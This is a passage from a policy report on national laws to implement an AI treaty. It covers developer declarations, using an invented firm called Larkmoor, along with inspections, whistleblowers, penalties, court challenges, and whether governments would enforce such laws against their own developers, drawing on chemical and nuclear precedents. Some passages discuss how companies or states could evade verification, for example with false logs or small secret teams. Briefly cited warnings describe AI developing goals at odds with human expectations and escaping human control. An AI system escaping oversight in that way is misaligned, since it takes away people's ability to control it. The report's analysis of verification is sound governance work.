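An existing agency can start sooner than a new one. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already collects chemical declarations and controls exports of AI chips, so it knows many of the companies. However, it is part of the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business. A new agency of the kind that Sanders and Casar want would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would need years to hire people who understand training clusters.

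Either way, the statute has to give the office power over companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 23 provisions that set up safety institutes, testing toolkits and the like without imposing a mechanism on anyone.

*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that a domestic regulator has the advantage in direct enforcement and a multilateral body has it in verification. The national authority can fine a developer on evidence that satisfies its own courts, while the treaty body needs evidence that a suspicious foreign government will accept. The national authority should therefore collect and preserve data in a form that outsiders can check later, even where its own officials would settle for less.

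The law could also require each developer to send the treaty body a cryptographic fingerprint of its declaration on the day it files with its government. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different string. The treaty body would learn nothing about the declaration's contents, but an inspector who later saw the original could tell whether anyone had changed it since filing. This would cost almost nothing and make it much harder for an official to alter a company's figures unnoticed. Governments would accept it more easily than a requirement to send full declarations directly, because they may want to remove military secrets first, and few would accept the kind of direct international authority over companies that Euratom has.

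### One developer's declaration

A developer's declaration should start from its accelerators, because a company can't duplicate them, and then account for what ran on them. Inspectors can't check a developer's output the way they check a chemical plant's. A plant that ships a tonne of thiodiglycol has a tonne less in its tank, but a developer that copies a model to another country still has the model, and its records need not show any loss. This is one reason MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues concentrates on hardware.

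Take an invented developer, Larkmoor, with annual revenue of $50 billion. Its declaration for the year might look like this.

| Subject | What Larkmoor declares | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000, with type, serial numbers and location | Invoices, rental contracts, delivery and disposal records |
| Training runs above the threshold | One, of 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days | Training code, job logs, power readings, saved copies of the model |
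| Training data | A list of datasets, each with a cryptographic fingerprint | The datasets, their sources, and the code that filtered them |
| Other use of the accelerators | Hours spent on smaller runs, experiments and serving customers | Job logs and customers' bills |

The last row is easy to forget and may be the most important, since without it the declaration could be correct but incomplete.

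A senior officer would sign a statement along these lines:

> I have made reasonable enquiries of the people who run the company's data centres and its training. This declaration covers every accelerator that the company, or any company it controls, owned, rented or used during the year in any country, and every training run above the threshold. To the best of my knowledge, it is true and complete. I understand that knowingly signing a false declaration is a crime, and that I must report any error within 14 days of learning of it.

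The statement covers completeness as well as correctness, and the duty to enquire makes it harder for the officer to plead ignorance. The legislature would have to decide who signs. A chief executive has the power to make the company comply but may know little about job logs, while the head of infrastructure knows the logs but could become a scapegoat. Requiring both to sign would be sensible. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires both the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify a company's financial reports.

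The fingerprints in the third row show that a dataset in Larkmoor's archive is the one it declared, but not that Larkmoor trained the model on that dataset, or on that dataset alone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gave confirming or refuting such a claim as an example of a verification problem. A later section tests the rest of Larkmoor's declaration against outside evidence.

### How long to keep the records

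Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which a verifier re-runs part of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust. The verifier might load the copy of the model that Larkmoor saved on day 37, train it on the declared data with the declared code, and see whether the result matches the copy from day 38. This only works if Larkmoor still has the data, the code and both copies of the model.

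Storage is affordable. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 16 terabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training. Ninety daily copies come to about 1,440 terabytes, which would cost roughly $350,000 a year at $20 per terabyte per month. The training run itself probably cost on the order of $100 million.

Security is a stronger objection, since every saved copy could be stolen. Privacy law or a court order may also require a developer to delete data that it must keep under the implementing law. The implementing law could let the developer lock such data away instead of deleting it. It could also require developers to keep full records for two years, and job logs, code and fingerprints for ten. Without the full data, investigators could no longer re-run the training after two years, but they could still check a whistleblower's account against the logs.

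### Entry and secrecy

Inspectors at a data centre can count accelerators, but the job logs may be on a server in another city. The law therefore needs to grant powers both to enter buildings and to demand records wherever the company keeps them. An American bill of March 2026 to halt the construction of large AI data centres would give the Energy Department inspection and subpoena powers to check data about each site, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

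Advance notice gives a company time to protect its secrets and to delete evidence. The draft treaty allows a state 24 hours to open a suspected site, and lets officials inspect people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Those inspections would stop someone from removing accelerators, but not from deleting a log. The logs would be better protected if Larkmoor sent the authority a fingerprint of them each day. Larkmoor could not then rewrite an old log without detection, and a missing log would itself be evidence. It could still write a false log on the day, but someone would have to plan the deception from the start.

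The law can't shield research data as the American chemical and nuclear statutes largely do, because that data is the main evidence about AI training, but it can limit how much information inspectors take away. Harack and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive material such as source code in tightly controlled rooms. They also describe a neutral data centre where an assessor could study the developer's files and send out only a yes or a no. Nobody has built such a facility, and a human assessor would still remember what they had seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, because operators could wipe the AI's memory afterwards.

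The law must also say who may receive the information. Under the British bill, the government could use what it learned from computing suppliers only for its functions under the Act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. This protects well against misuse, but officials could not lawfully use the data in a state declaration unless those functions include reporting to a treaty body. An implementing law should name the treaty body as a recipient and list what it may receive.

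### Employees who report violations

The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials who report violations in good faith, along with their families. It would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented such reports and require parties to offer whistleblowers asylum.

The law would have to specify whom employees may tell about suspected violations, which is a hard choice. Allowing reports only to the national authority keeps the company's secrets in the country, but such reports are useless if the authority is complicit. A government may, however, see direct reports to the treaty body as legalised espionage. One compromise is to allow direct reports only on a short list of subjects, such as undeclared accelerators or false FLOP figures, and to exclude model weights and algorithms.

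Employees can't report a false declaration if they have never seen it. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff confidentially read some of what their employer has claimed, and giving them regular meetings with verifiers so that talking to one does not look suspicious. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If everyone on such a list knew of a lie and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 25% for GPT-4 and 71% for Gemini. With 30 people it would be only 3%, so a company could greatly reduce its risk of exposure by confining the secret to a small team. Keeping the team small becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

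Financial rewards may persuade more people to come forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, a 2026 study of whistleblower programmes, argues that an AI whistleblower office must both attract and process tips, and points to the American financial regulators' programmes as a model. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which would be at least $150 million on a fine of $1.5 billion. Rewards this large would also attract false and frivolous tips, so the office would need enough staff to sort them.

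### Rented computers abroad

Suppose Larkmoor trains a model on rented accelerators in another country. Its home government can't send inspectors there, but it can still require Larkmoor to declare the run, because the home country's courts still have jurisdiction over the company and its officers. The law should cover any run that the company orders or controls, wherever the accelerators are. The host country should require the data centre to report the same run. If both countries are parties to the treaty, the treaty body can compare the two reports.

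If the host country has not joined the treaty, there is no second report and no government obliged to admit inspectors. The law could forbid large runs in such countries, which would close this gap but might encourage developers to move their headquarters there. It could instead allow the runs if the rental contract guaranteed inspectors access. This is more flexible, but the contract would help little if the host government blocked the visit. A ban seems justified for runs near the top of the permitted range, particularly if the treaty also denies non-parties advanced chips, as the draft treaty would.

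### The government's own projects

Two parts of the British bill end with "This Part binds the Crown", so its prohibitions and monitoring rules would apply to the government too. Most armed forces would resist this, but exempting them would create the same gap as the national security exclusion in the American nuclear statute.

A law could require the government to declare how much hardware it is withholding. The government might report that it had withheld 20,000 accelerators for defence, without saying where they were or what they did. Other parties would then know the amount and could object if it grew. Harack and colleagues go further with a proposal, which they call speculative, for military data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the hardware, seal the container and install sensors. The armed forces could then move the container to a secret location while it continued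 to transmit evidence of what its chips were doing.

### Making a lie unprofitable

A company that cares only about money will lie if the gain from lying is greater than the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. For illustration, if a false declaration would earn Larkmoor $500 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must exceed $500 million ÷ 0.2, or $2.5 billion, to deter the lie.

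| Maximum penalty | Expected cost at p = 0.2 | Expected cost at p = 0.4 | A $500 million lie pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, as in California | $200,000 | $400,000 | It always pays |
| 3% of revenue, as in the EU ($1.5 billion) | $300 million | $600 million | 33% |
| 10% of revenue ($5 billion) | $1 billion | $2 billion | 10% |

A European-style fine doesn't deter a violation when the chance of detection is 20%, but does when it is 40%. Better logs, more inspectors and protection for whistleblowers can therefore deter violations as much as a larger fine. The calculation also overstates the fine's effect, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. If Larkmoor expected to pay half the maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67% for the fine to deter it.

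Taking away the gain also helps deter lying. If Larkmoor had to give up the $500 million whenever officials caught it, a $1.5 billion fine would deter the lie at any detection rate above 25%. The British bill does something similar for its main offences by requiring the court to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the model's weights. But again, software is easy to copy, so nobody can be certain that the court has destroyed every copy.

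The British bill sets a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or £18 million if that is higher, for developing superintelligence. It punishes concealing information with up to two years in prison, a fine with no stated limit, or both. An implementing law that relies on declarations should also apply its heaviest company fine to false declarations.

If lying would give a developer a lead over every competitor, there might be no fine large enough to deter it. If the lie were worth $5 billion to Larkmoor and had a 20% chance of being detected, the fine would have to exceed $25 billion, half of the company's revenue. Two other penalties look better in such cases.

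People who are personally liable can't pass the penalty on to shareholders. An executive may accept a 20% risk of a fine that the company pays but refuse a 20% risk of prison. The American bill provides for up to 20 years in prison for breaking its prohibitions, according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The British bill treats an individual who shares responsibility for a company's offence as having committed it, with a defence for those who could not reasonably have known. But prosecutors must usually prove what a particular person knew, and executives may arrange to know little, which the signed statement is meant to make harder.

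Losing its licence would cost a developer far more than any fine, and the authority can impose this penalty without proving anyone's state of mind. A three-month suspension could cost Larkmoor up to $12.5 billion in revenue. The law would first have to require a licence for large training runs, as nuclear law does for holding nuclear material. Sanders and Casar would go as far as a "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving the company. But suspension also hurts customers and employees who did nothing wrong, and the threat will be less of a deterrent to a developer that doubts its government would use the power.

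### Objections a developer could take to court

American developers would have the strongest constitutional arguments, so a law that survives there could probably survive in most places.

A developer would invoke the Fourth Amendment against searches. The Supreme Court lets officials inspect a few closely regulated industries without a warrant, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. AI is unlikely to join them soon. The law can meet this objection by using administrative warrants, as the chemical statute does for routine inspections. If a warrant takes a day, daily fingerprints reduce the harm from the delay.

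The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination does not cover companies, so Larkmoor could not refuse to declare a run because the run was illegal. The officer who signs the declaration may have a stronger claim. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Court held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register for a gambling tax, because registering would have amounted to a confession. A declaration of lawful training runs is more like an ordinary tax return, which people must file. But if a treaty bans runs above a certain size, requiring someone to report a banned run begins to resemble *Marchetti*. The legislature could solve this by barring prosecutors from using an honest declaration against the person who signed it, while leaving the company fully liable.

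A developer might also argue that compulsory declarations violate its freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court objected that the law compelled them to express opinions on controversial questions. A count of accelerators is a fact, and Larkmoor would report it confidentially to a regulator, so a court should be much more likely to uphold the declaration requirement. A clause requiring developers to give their views on the risk of catastrophe would be easier to challenge.

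Trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had a claim over data it gave a federal agency while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not over data it submitted with legal notice that the agency might disclose it. An AI law should therefore state from the start exactly what the treaty body will see, to protect the government from claims over authorised sharing. This doesn't settle who pays if an inspector leaks a model's weights, so a legislature may have to cap the compensation or limit what inspectors can copy.

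Developers could also challenge very large fines as disproportionate. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man who had failed to report that he was taking the money out of the country. It found the forfeiture grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence that had caused little harm. A developer facing a $5 billion fine for a false form would cite this case. The statute should therefore explain that the declaration matters because other countries limit their own AI development in reliance on it.

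The draft treaty's ban on certain research would be harder to defend than any of these clauses, because it also covers teaching and publishing. The nearest American precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

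## Whether governments would enforce such a law against their own AI developers

Even if an implementing law survived every court challenge, the government would still have to be willing to enforce it, and it may badly want the companies the law covers to succeed. Governments have faced milder versions of this conflict under earlier treaties. The United States, for example, had pressed for the Chemical Weapons Convention for years and had little to hide, yet it kept its private plants out of the verification system until 2000.

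### Three years late

The United States joined the Convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect, and the declarations for its chemical industry were due within months. Congress first had to pass a law obliging companies to file. According to Bowman's briefing for Congress, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 1997. The House then attached the text to a bill imposing sanctions over Iran's missile programme, and President Bill Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998 because he objected to the sanctions. In October 1998 Congress put the chemical provisions into a large spending bill, which Clinton signed. The dispute over sanctions contributed to the 17-month delay between the Senate vote and the final law.

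The new law left the president to decide which agencies would write the regulations. Smithson's summer 1999 essay *Still Rudderless* reports that the agencies argued over this for eight months, until Clinton settled the matter with an executive order that June. The Commerce Department issued its regulations on 30 December 1999 and gave companies until 30 March 2000 to file (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*). *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hersh and colleagues, 2001) dates the American declarations to April 2000, while other accounts date them to early May.

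Until then the United States was in what diplomats called "technical non-compliance". Smithson considered such language a euphemism for breaking a binding obligation, and legally she was right. The government had declared its own weapons depots and former weapons factories and let inspectors into them, but for three years it failed to provide information from private companies, which is also what an AI treaty would need most.

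Because of the American delay, the OPCW moved some of the inspections it had planned for American plants in 1999 to other countries, so foreign companies were inspected more often than their American competitors. European states refused further inspections in 1999 until the United States complied, according to Tucker in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2001 assessment of the treaty. Iran, which was also late, could point to the American example.

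A similar delay would do more damage to an AI treaty, because AI changes much faster than the chemical industry. Developers could finish several generations of models in the meantime without telling anyone.

A legislature could guard against this by naming the responsible agency in the statute and requiring developers to file on a temporary form if the regulations are late. A country could also pass its law before it ratifies, as Britain did with its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996. That keeps the country from breaking its commitment, although it may delay the treaty.

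### The exemptions Congress wrote

The American law also gave the United States easier terms than the Convention does. In the text published by BIS, the president may refuse an inspection of "any facility" if it could endanger American national security. Another clause forbids sending samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

A less noticed clause exempts American companies from declaring a product that contains less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. In May 2000 the parties agreed on a threshold of 30%. A plant making large amounts of a product that was half triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical common in cosmetics, would therefore have to declare it in most countries but not in the United States.

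Supporters of the exemptions wanted to protect military and commercial secrets. Some Clinton administration officials said the president's power to refuse an inspection was standard legal language, useful against a frivolous request for a challenge inspection. Others said it was harmless because no president would use it. Officials also suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory so that it could analyze samples in the United States.

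Critics had good answers to most of this. Under the Convention, the OPCW's Executive Council can already stop a frivolous challenge inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. Senator Pete Domenici argued that if nobody meant to use the power, including it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". The other parties would have had to approve a mobile laboratory, and Smithson doubted that they would trust an American analysis of an American sample. The defenders' worry about secrets was more reasonable, because a sample can reveal a company's process as well as a banned chemical. But the Convention had its own confidentiality rules, which the chemical industry and the Pentagon had both accepted.

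In 1998, before the law passed, Smithson predicted in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes". By the time she wrote again in 1999, two governments had told the head of the OPCW that they would copy the ban on exporting samples. Tucker reported in 2001 that India and Russia had taken steps to copy the exemptions.

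*The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Parliament of India, 2000) allows the government to refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the visit contrary to national security or to India's "economic interests". This covers fewer places than the American clause but adds economic interests as a ground for refusal, which Congress had not claimed. Another section of the Act, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside India, in wording close to that of the American law. India might have wanted such clauses even without the American example, since it had a chemical weapons stockpile to protect from scrutiny, but the American law made it hard for the United States to object.

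The same kind of copying could happen under an AI treaty. If the first large country to pass an implementing law exempted any developer with a defence contract, legislators in the next country could use its text as a model and cite it to justify the same exemption.

### Stricter than the companies

After American plants were opened to inspection, the government still controlled how often inspections took place. The Commerce Department said it lacked the money and staff to host as many visits as the OPCW wanted. It planned to accept only one team at a time, with at least a week between visits. If each visit lasted the full four days allowed for a Schedule 2 plant, that schedule would permit about 33 visits a year in the world's largest chemical industry.

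Officials and inspectors also disagreed about access. American officials drew the boundaries of the inspected plants narrowly and would not open other buildings on the same site unless the inspectors named a specific ambiguity. In Tucker's account, the companies were generally willing to compromise and the officials were not. Goldman, a Commerce Department official whose office hosted the visits, defended the American position in 2002. He said that the Convention required inspectors to state an ambiguity before going beyond the declared plant, but that they had demanded entry to buildings picked at random. He also said that the OPCW accepted that the dispute was about interpretation, not suspected cheating. Inspectors later began to give reasons, officials let them in, and the two sides resolved every open question.

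The same thing had happened earlier at military sites. American officials would not let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, citing safety. Smithson reports that they privately admitted some containers were not full, and that weighing them would expose errors in the declaration, which had assumed they were. The officials were trying to avoid embarrassment, not hide weapons, and the United States was destroying these stocks. India then balked at weighing too, while Russia and South Korea repeated the American arguments for limiting tags and samples almost word for word.

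The chemical industry had not asked for most of this. Its main trade association supported the treaty and called the burden of inspection acceptable, although Congress did ease reporting on by-products, largely to help paper manufacturers. A government may therefore guard a company's secrets more closely than the company does. This seems likely with AI, because officials may consider a leading developer's methods national secrets even when the developer would show them to an inspector in a locked room.

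### South Korea, Syria and Iran

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium. The average enrichment was about 10% and the highest 77%. A bomb needs kilograms of uranium, usually enriched to about 90%. The government also admitted that researchers had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s.

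South Korea's existing safeguards agreement already required it to declare this material. The Additional Protocol, which took effect there in February 2004, added a duty to declare research, so officials had to ask their laboratories what they had been doing. The government said this was how it discovered the laser experiments, which scientists had conducted without its knowledge. That is believable for such a small amount, though a government that had known about the experiments would have said the same. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. For AI, the case supports asking developers about all their computing, because a government that has to make a full declaration may discover work at its own laboratories that it did not know about.

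Syria's government knowingly concealed parts of its chemical weapons programme after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. It submitted its declaration ahead of the deadline, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But the OPCW also kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration. It raised 26 issues, of which only seven have been settled, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

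In 2020 an OPCW investigation found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. The Executive Council inferred that Syria had kept undeclared weapons and gave it 90 days to declare them. Syria did not, and in April 2021 it lost its rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, but this did not change the government's behaviour.

A new government took power in December 2024 and opened the sites. The OPCW now has information on more than 100 locations that may have been involved, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 its inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026 to add facilities, munitions and storage sites, according to Abdulghany (2026) in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, although 19 issues were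 still open. Even a willing government has trouble correcting such a record. After Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, they disappeared, and the army opened an inquiry.

The OPCW had therefore long known that the declaration was false, but it could not establish the truth for over a decade, and did so only after a war had removed the government that lied. In that time, an AI developer could train a model and use it for years.

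Iran, by contrast, restricted inspection openly, by law. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's parliament responded with a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA and required the approval of the Supreme National Security Council, the country's highest security body, for further inspections. In September the United States told the board that Iran had "adopted legislation placing undue conditions on its cooperation" and had stopped meeting its most basic obligations (Iran Watch, *U.S. Statement*, 2025). The United States was hardly neutral, since it had just bombed the sites, but the IAEA's failure to verify material there supports the main charge. Iran argued that it could not admit inspectors without guarantees for the safety of its plants and scientists.

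International law doesn't accept a national statute as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but in practice the statute still binds the officials who would have to let inspectors in. A parliament that can pass an implementing law can also pass one restricting inspections, as Iran's did, particularly after an attack or during a crisis. An AI treaty between rivals would have to survive such moments.

### Telling the failures apart

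Delay, narrow drafting, lax enforcement and deliberate deceit can all leave a state's declaration incomplete, but they leave different signs.

| Failure | Past example | What other governments can see | What it might look like for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | American industry declarations, 1997–2000 | A deadline has passed and no declaration has arrived | Developers finish large runs while agencies argue over the regulations |
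| Narrow drafting | American and Indian exemptions; in an extreme form, Iran's law | The text of the statute | The law exempts every developer that works for the armed forces |
| Lax enforcement | South Korea's oversight of its laboratory, if the government did not know | Few audits or penalties; figures that conflict with a trading partner's | The regulator accepts a developer's FLOP figure without looking at the logs |
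| Deliberate deceit | Syria's declaration of 2013 | Often nothing in the paperwork | Officials remove a training run from the state's declaration |

A dishonest government may appear more compliant than an honest one. Syria under Bashar al-Assad filed on time and let inspectors watch the destruction of everything it had declared, but its declaration was incomplete. The United States under Clinton was more trustworthy, even though it filed three years late and argued with inspectors about the definition of a plant.

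Lax enforcement is the hardest of these to prove, because a country with no prosecutions may have honest companies. It can also be a deliberate choice that officials never put in writing, as when Britain dropped a bribery investigation into the arms maker BAE Systems in 2006, which a later section describes. According to Goldman, only 46% of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had told the OPCW by 2002 that they had passed criminal penalties. Outsiders could not be sure that the other governments had any means of punishing a violation.

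The failures can also overlap. A government that intends to hide one large training run may benefit from issuing its regulations late, because other parties could mistake the delay for the kind of confusion that held up the American chemical law. They should be more concerned if the government misses a second deadline or doesn't explain the delay.

### Why a government might shield its developers

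Rivalry between countries is the most obvious reason a government might not enforce such a law against its own AI developers. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI while President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations at the same time. Governments could fine an ink maker without fearing that this would help their main rival, but if American officials suspended Larkmoor, the invented developer from the previous section, for three months over a false declaration, Chinese developers would have three months to catch up.

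The armed forces also use commercial models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An official who wanted to revoke such a company's licence would have to justify to military leaders the loss of software they use. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen would not help, because it concerns how armed forces use models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the Treasury secretary as saying that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. A government could honour this fully and still hide how a developer had trained a model.

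A developer's economic importance also discourages enforcement. If officials suspended Larkmoor's service, the banks, hospitals and software firms that depend on its models would complain to their representatives within hours, and Larkmoor would probably not have to lobby. A government can avoid this backlash by using penalties that leave the service running, such as fines or a ban on new training runs, but these hurt the company less.

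Europe's record shows how much a developer's nationality may affect enforcement. The European Commission's pursuit of OpenAI and Anthropic looks like firm enforcement, but both companies are American, and the Commission's willingness to act against a European developer is untested. In November 2023, during negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany had domestic developers to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. A Chatham House analysis describes the EU as retreating on technology regulation, partly because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash, though the Commission's recent requests suggest that the retreat is not complete.

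Officials also depend on developers to help them understand what they inspect. The Commerce Department was short of staff to inspect chemical plants in 2000, even though chemical engineering was already a century old and many people outside the companies understood it. Far fewer people can read a large developer's job logs and judge whether the FLOP figure is right, and developers can pay them more than a ministry can. A regulator with no corrupt motive may therefore accept a company's account because the people able to dispute it work for the company.

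The national authority may also have conflicting duties. India's Act puts the authority under central government control and gives it wide powers over companies, including the power to cut off their electricity. The same office must answer any "frivolous or defamatory" inspection request that another state makes against India, according to the Parliament of India's gazette text. Its staff therefore both police Indian companies and defend them against foreign accusations. An AI law could give these jobs to different offices, so that staff who find a false declaration would not also have to explain it to other states.

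### Why a government might want the truth

A government that fears its own developers has a reason to watch them whatever other countries do. Chinese officials have recently described the danger in strong terms. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that a Chinese government safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that policymakers have been preparing for such risks.

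These warnings should not be read as promises. The *Qiushi* essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Even if China's leaders mean every word, their fear explains why they would make developers tell them the truth, but not why they would share it with Washington. A government with full control of its developers can lie to other countries more easily, because no developer will dare to contradict it.

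American statements on AI regulation are mixed. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, the day after opposing global regulation, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The statements are compatible if he objects to a worldwide regulator but would accept a bargain with China. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little, so the two governments have not yet said publicly what the guardrails are. Neither has promised to open its developers to the other's inspectors.

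Fear of retaliation is a stronger reason for governments to enforce the law, because it worked at least partly under the Chemical Weapons Convention. When the European states stopped accepting inspections in 1999, the United States lost information it wanted about other countries' plants. It issued its regulations by the end of that year, though it was already drafting them and the protest may only have sped up the work. In an AI treaty dominated by two countries, each could respond to the other's evasion at once by closing its own data centres to inspectors.

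The same fear can also discourage governments from requesting inspections. The United States publicly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but never requested a challenge inspection there. Tucker suggests that it may have feared a retaliatory inspection on American soil, or having to reveal its intelligence. Two governments with something to hide might tacitly agree not to inspect each other closely.

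Companies may want enforcement if it also reaches their competitors. A developer that honestly declares all its runs loses business to one that does not, so it has a reason to press the government to enforce the law and perhaps to report what it knows. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) cautions, however, that Anthropic's warnings about AI should not become a cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. A large developer can afford lawyers and a compliance department, and may welcome a law that its smaller competitors cannot afford to obey. Its support would fade if it believed that foreign developers were cheating.

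The chemical companies had a further reason to want the United States in the Convention. Since April 2000, parties have been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. If the United States had stayed out, its companies would have lost customers in most of the world, and their trade association warned of up to $600 million a year in lost exports. The draft AI treaty discussed earlier would similarly deny advanced chips to countries that do not join.

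But a penalty for staying out of a treaty only gives countries a reason to join, and they may still be dishonest afterwards. The United States was a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention during the three years it made no industry declarations, and its companies kept their access to foreign markets. Syria's penalty for lying was the loss of its vote rather than of its trade. An AI treaty could make chip deliveries depend on complete declarations and open inspections as well as on membership. This would put real pressure on countries that import their chips, but less on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on China, which is building its own supply.

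### The case for each answer

One argument for expecting governments to enforce the law is that most eventually did so under the chemical treaty. India and South Korea declared stockpiles of chemical weapons after denying for years that they had any. About 30 of the first 100 or so parties missed the 1997 deadline for their initial paperwork, but by May 2000 the OPCW had received all the outstanding initial declarations, as Zanders and colleagues report. The American delay seems to have come from neglect and bureaucratic rivalry rather than a plan to cheat. Governments would also have a motive to enforce an AI law that they lacked with chemical weapons, because a model that escapes control may do its first damage in the country that trained it.

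The reply is that governments joining the Chemical Weapons Convention were giving up weapons they no longer valued much. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would renounce chemical weapons. Declaring private plants did almost no military harm to the United States, yet the country was three years late in doing so and gave itself exemptions. Governments want advanced AI for their armies and economies, so they will be far more reluctant to report on their most capable models than they were to report on chemical plants.

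Whether a government would enforce the law against its own developers depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders think AI training is. Suppose a government could gain an advantage worth 1 unit by hiding a large training run, and would lose 3 units if the other side found out and abandoned the treaty. Hiding the run is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below one third. Now suppose its leaders also believe there is a 5% chance that the run will cause a disaster at home that does 20 units of damage. The expected damage is 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, which cancels the gain, so hiding the run brings no net benefit even if nobody ever discovers it. These numbers are invented, but a fairly small change in how leaders see the danger could discourage cheating as much as a large improvement in inspection.

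Governments would enforce such a law against their own developers only if their leaders thought that a large unsupervised training run threatened their own country, and not only that a rival might complete one first. They would also need to be able to see that the other side was complying, and to have officials who could check a developer's figures without its help. Governments would fail to enforce the law only if a hidden run would bring a useful lead before anyone exposed it, and if leaders feared falling behind more than losing control of a model. At the end of 2026, both Washington and Beijing express some of each fear in their public statements.

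Enforcement may also differ between developers in the same country. A government could enforce the law in good faith against dozens of ordinary companies, whose training runs matter little to its security, but make an exception for the one or two developers that train models for its armed forces. Its enforcement statistics would look good, with audits, fines and perhaps a prosecution, but the few runs it left out would matter more to the other treaty parties than all the runs it declared.

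## Checking a state's declarations against outside evidence

A government that leaves a training run out of its declaration controls its own records, but not those of the suppliers who sold the accelerators and provided the electricity. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have long used such outside records to check what governments tell them, with mixed results.

### When exports and imports don't match

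A scheduled chemical that crosses a border should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's declarations, which the OPCW compares. In a worked example from the OPCW, one state declares exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the other declares importing 20, a discrepancy of 35 tonnes.

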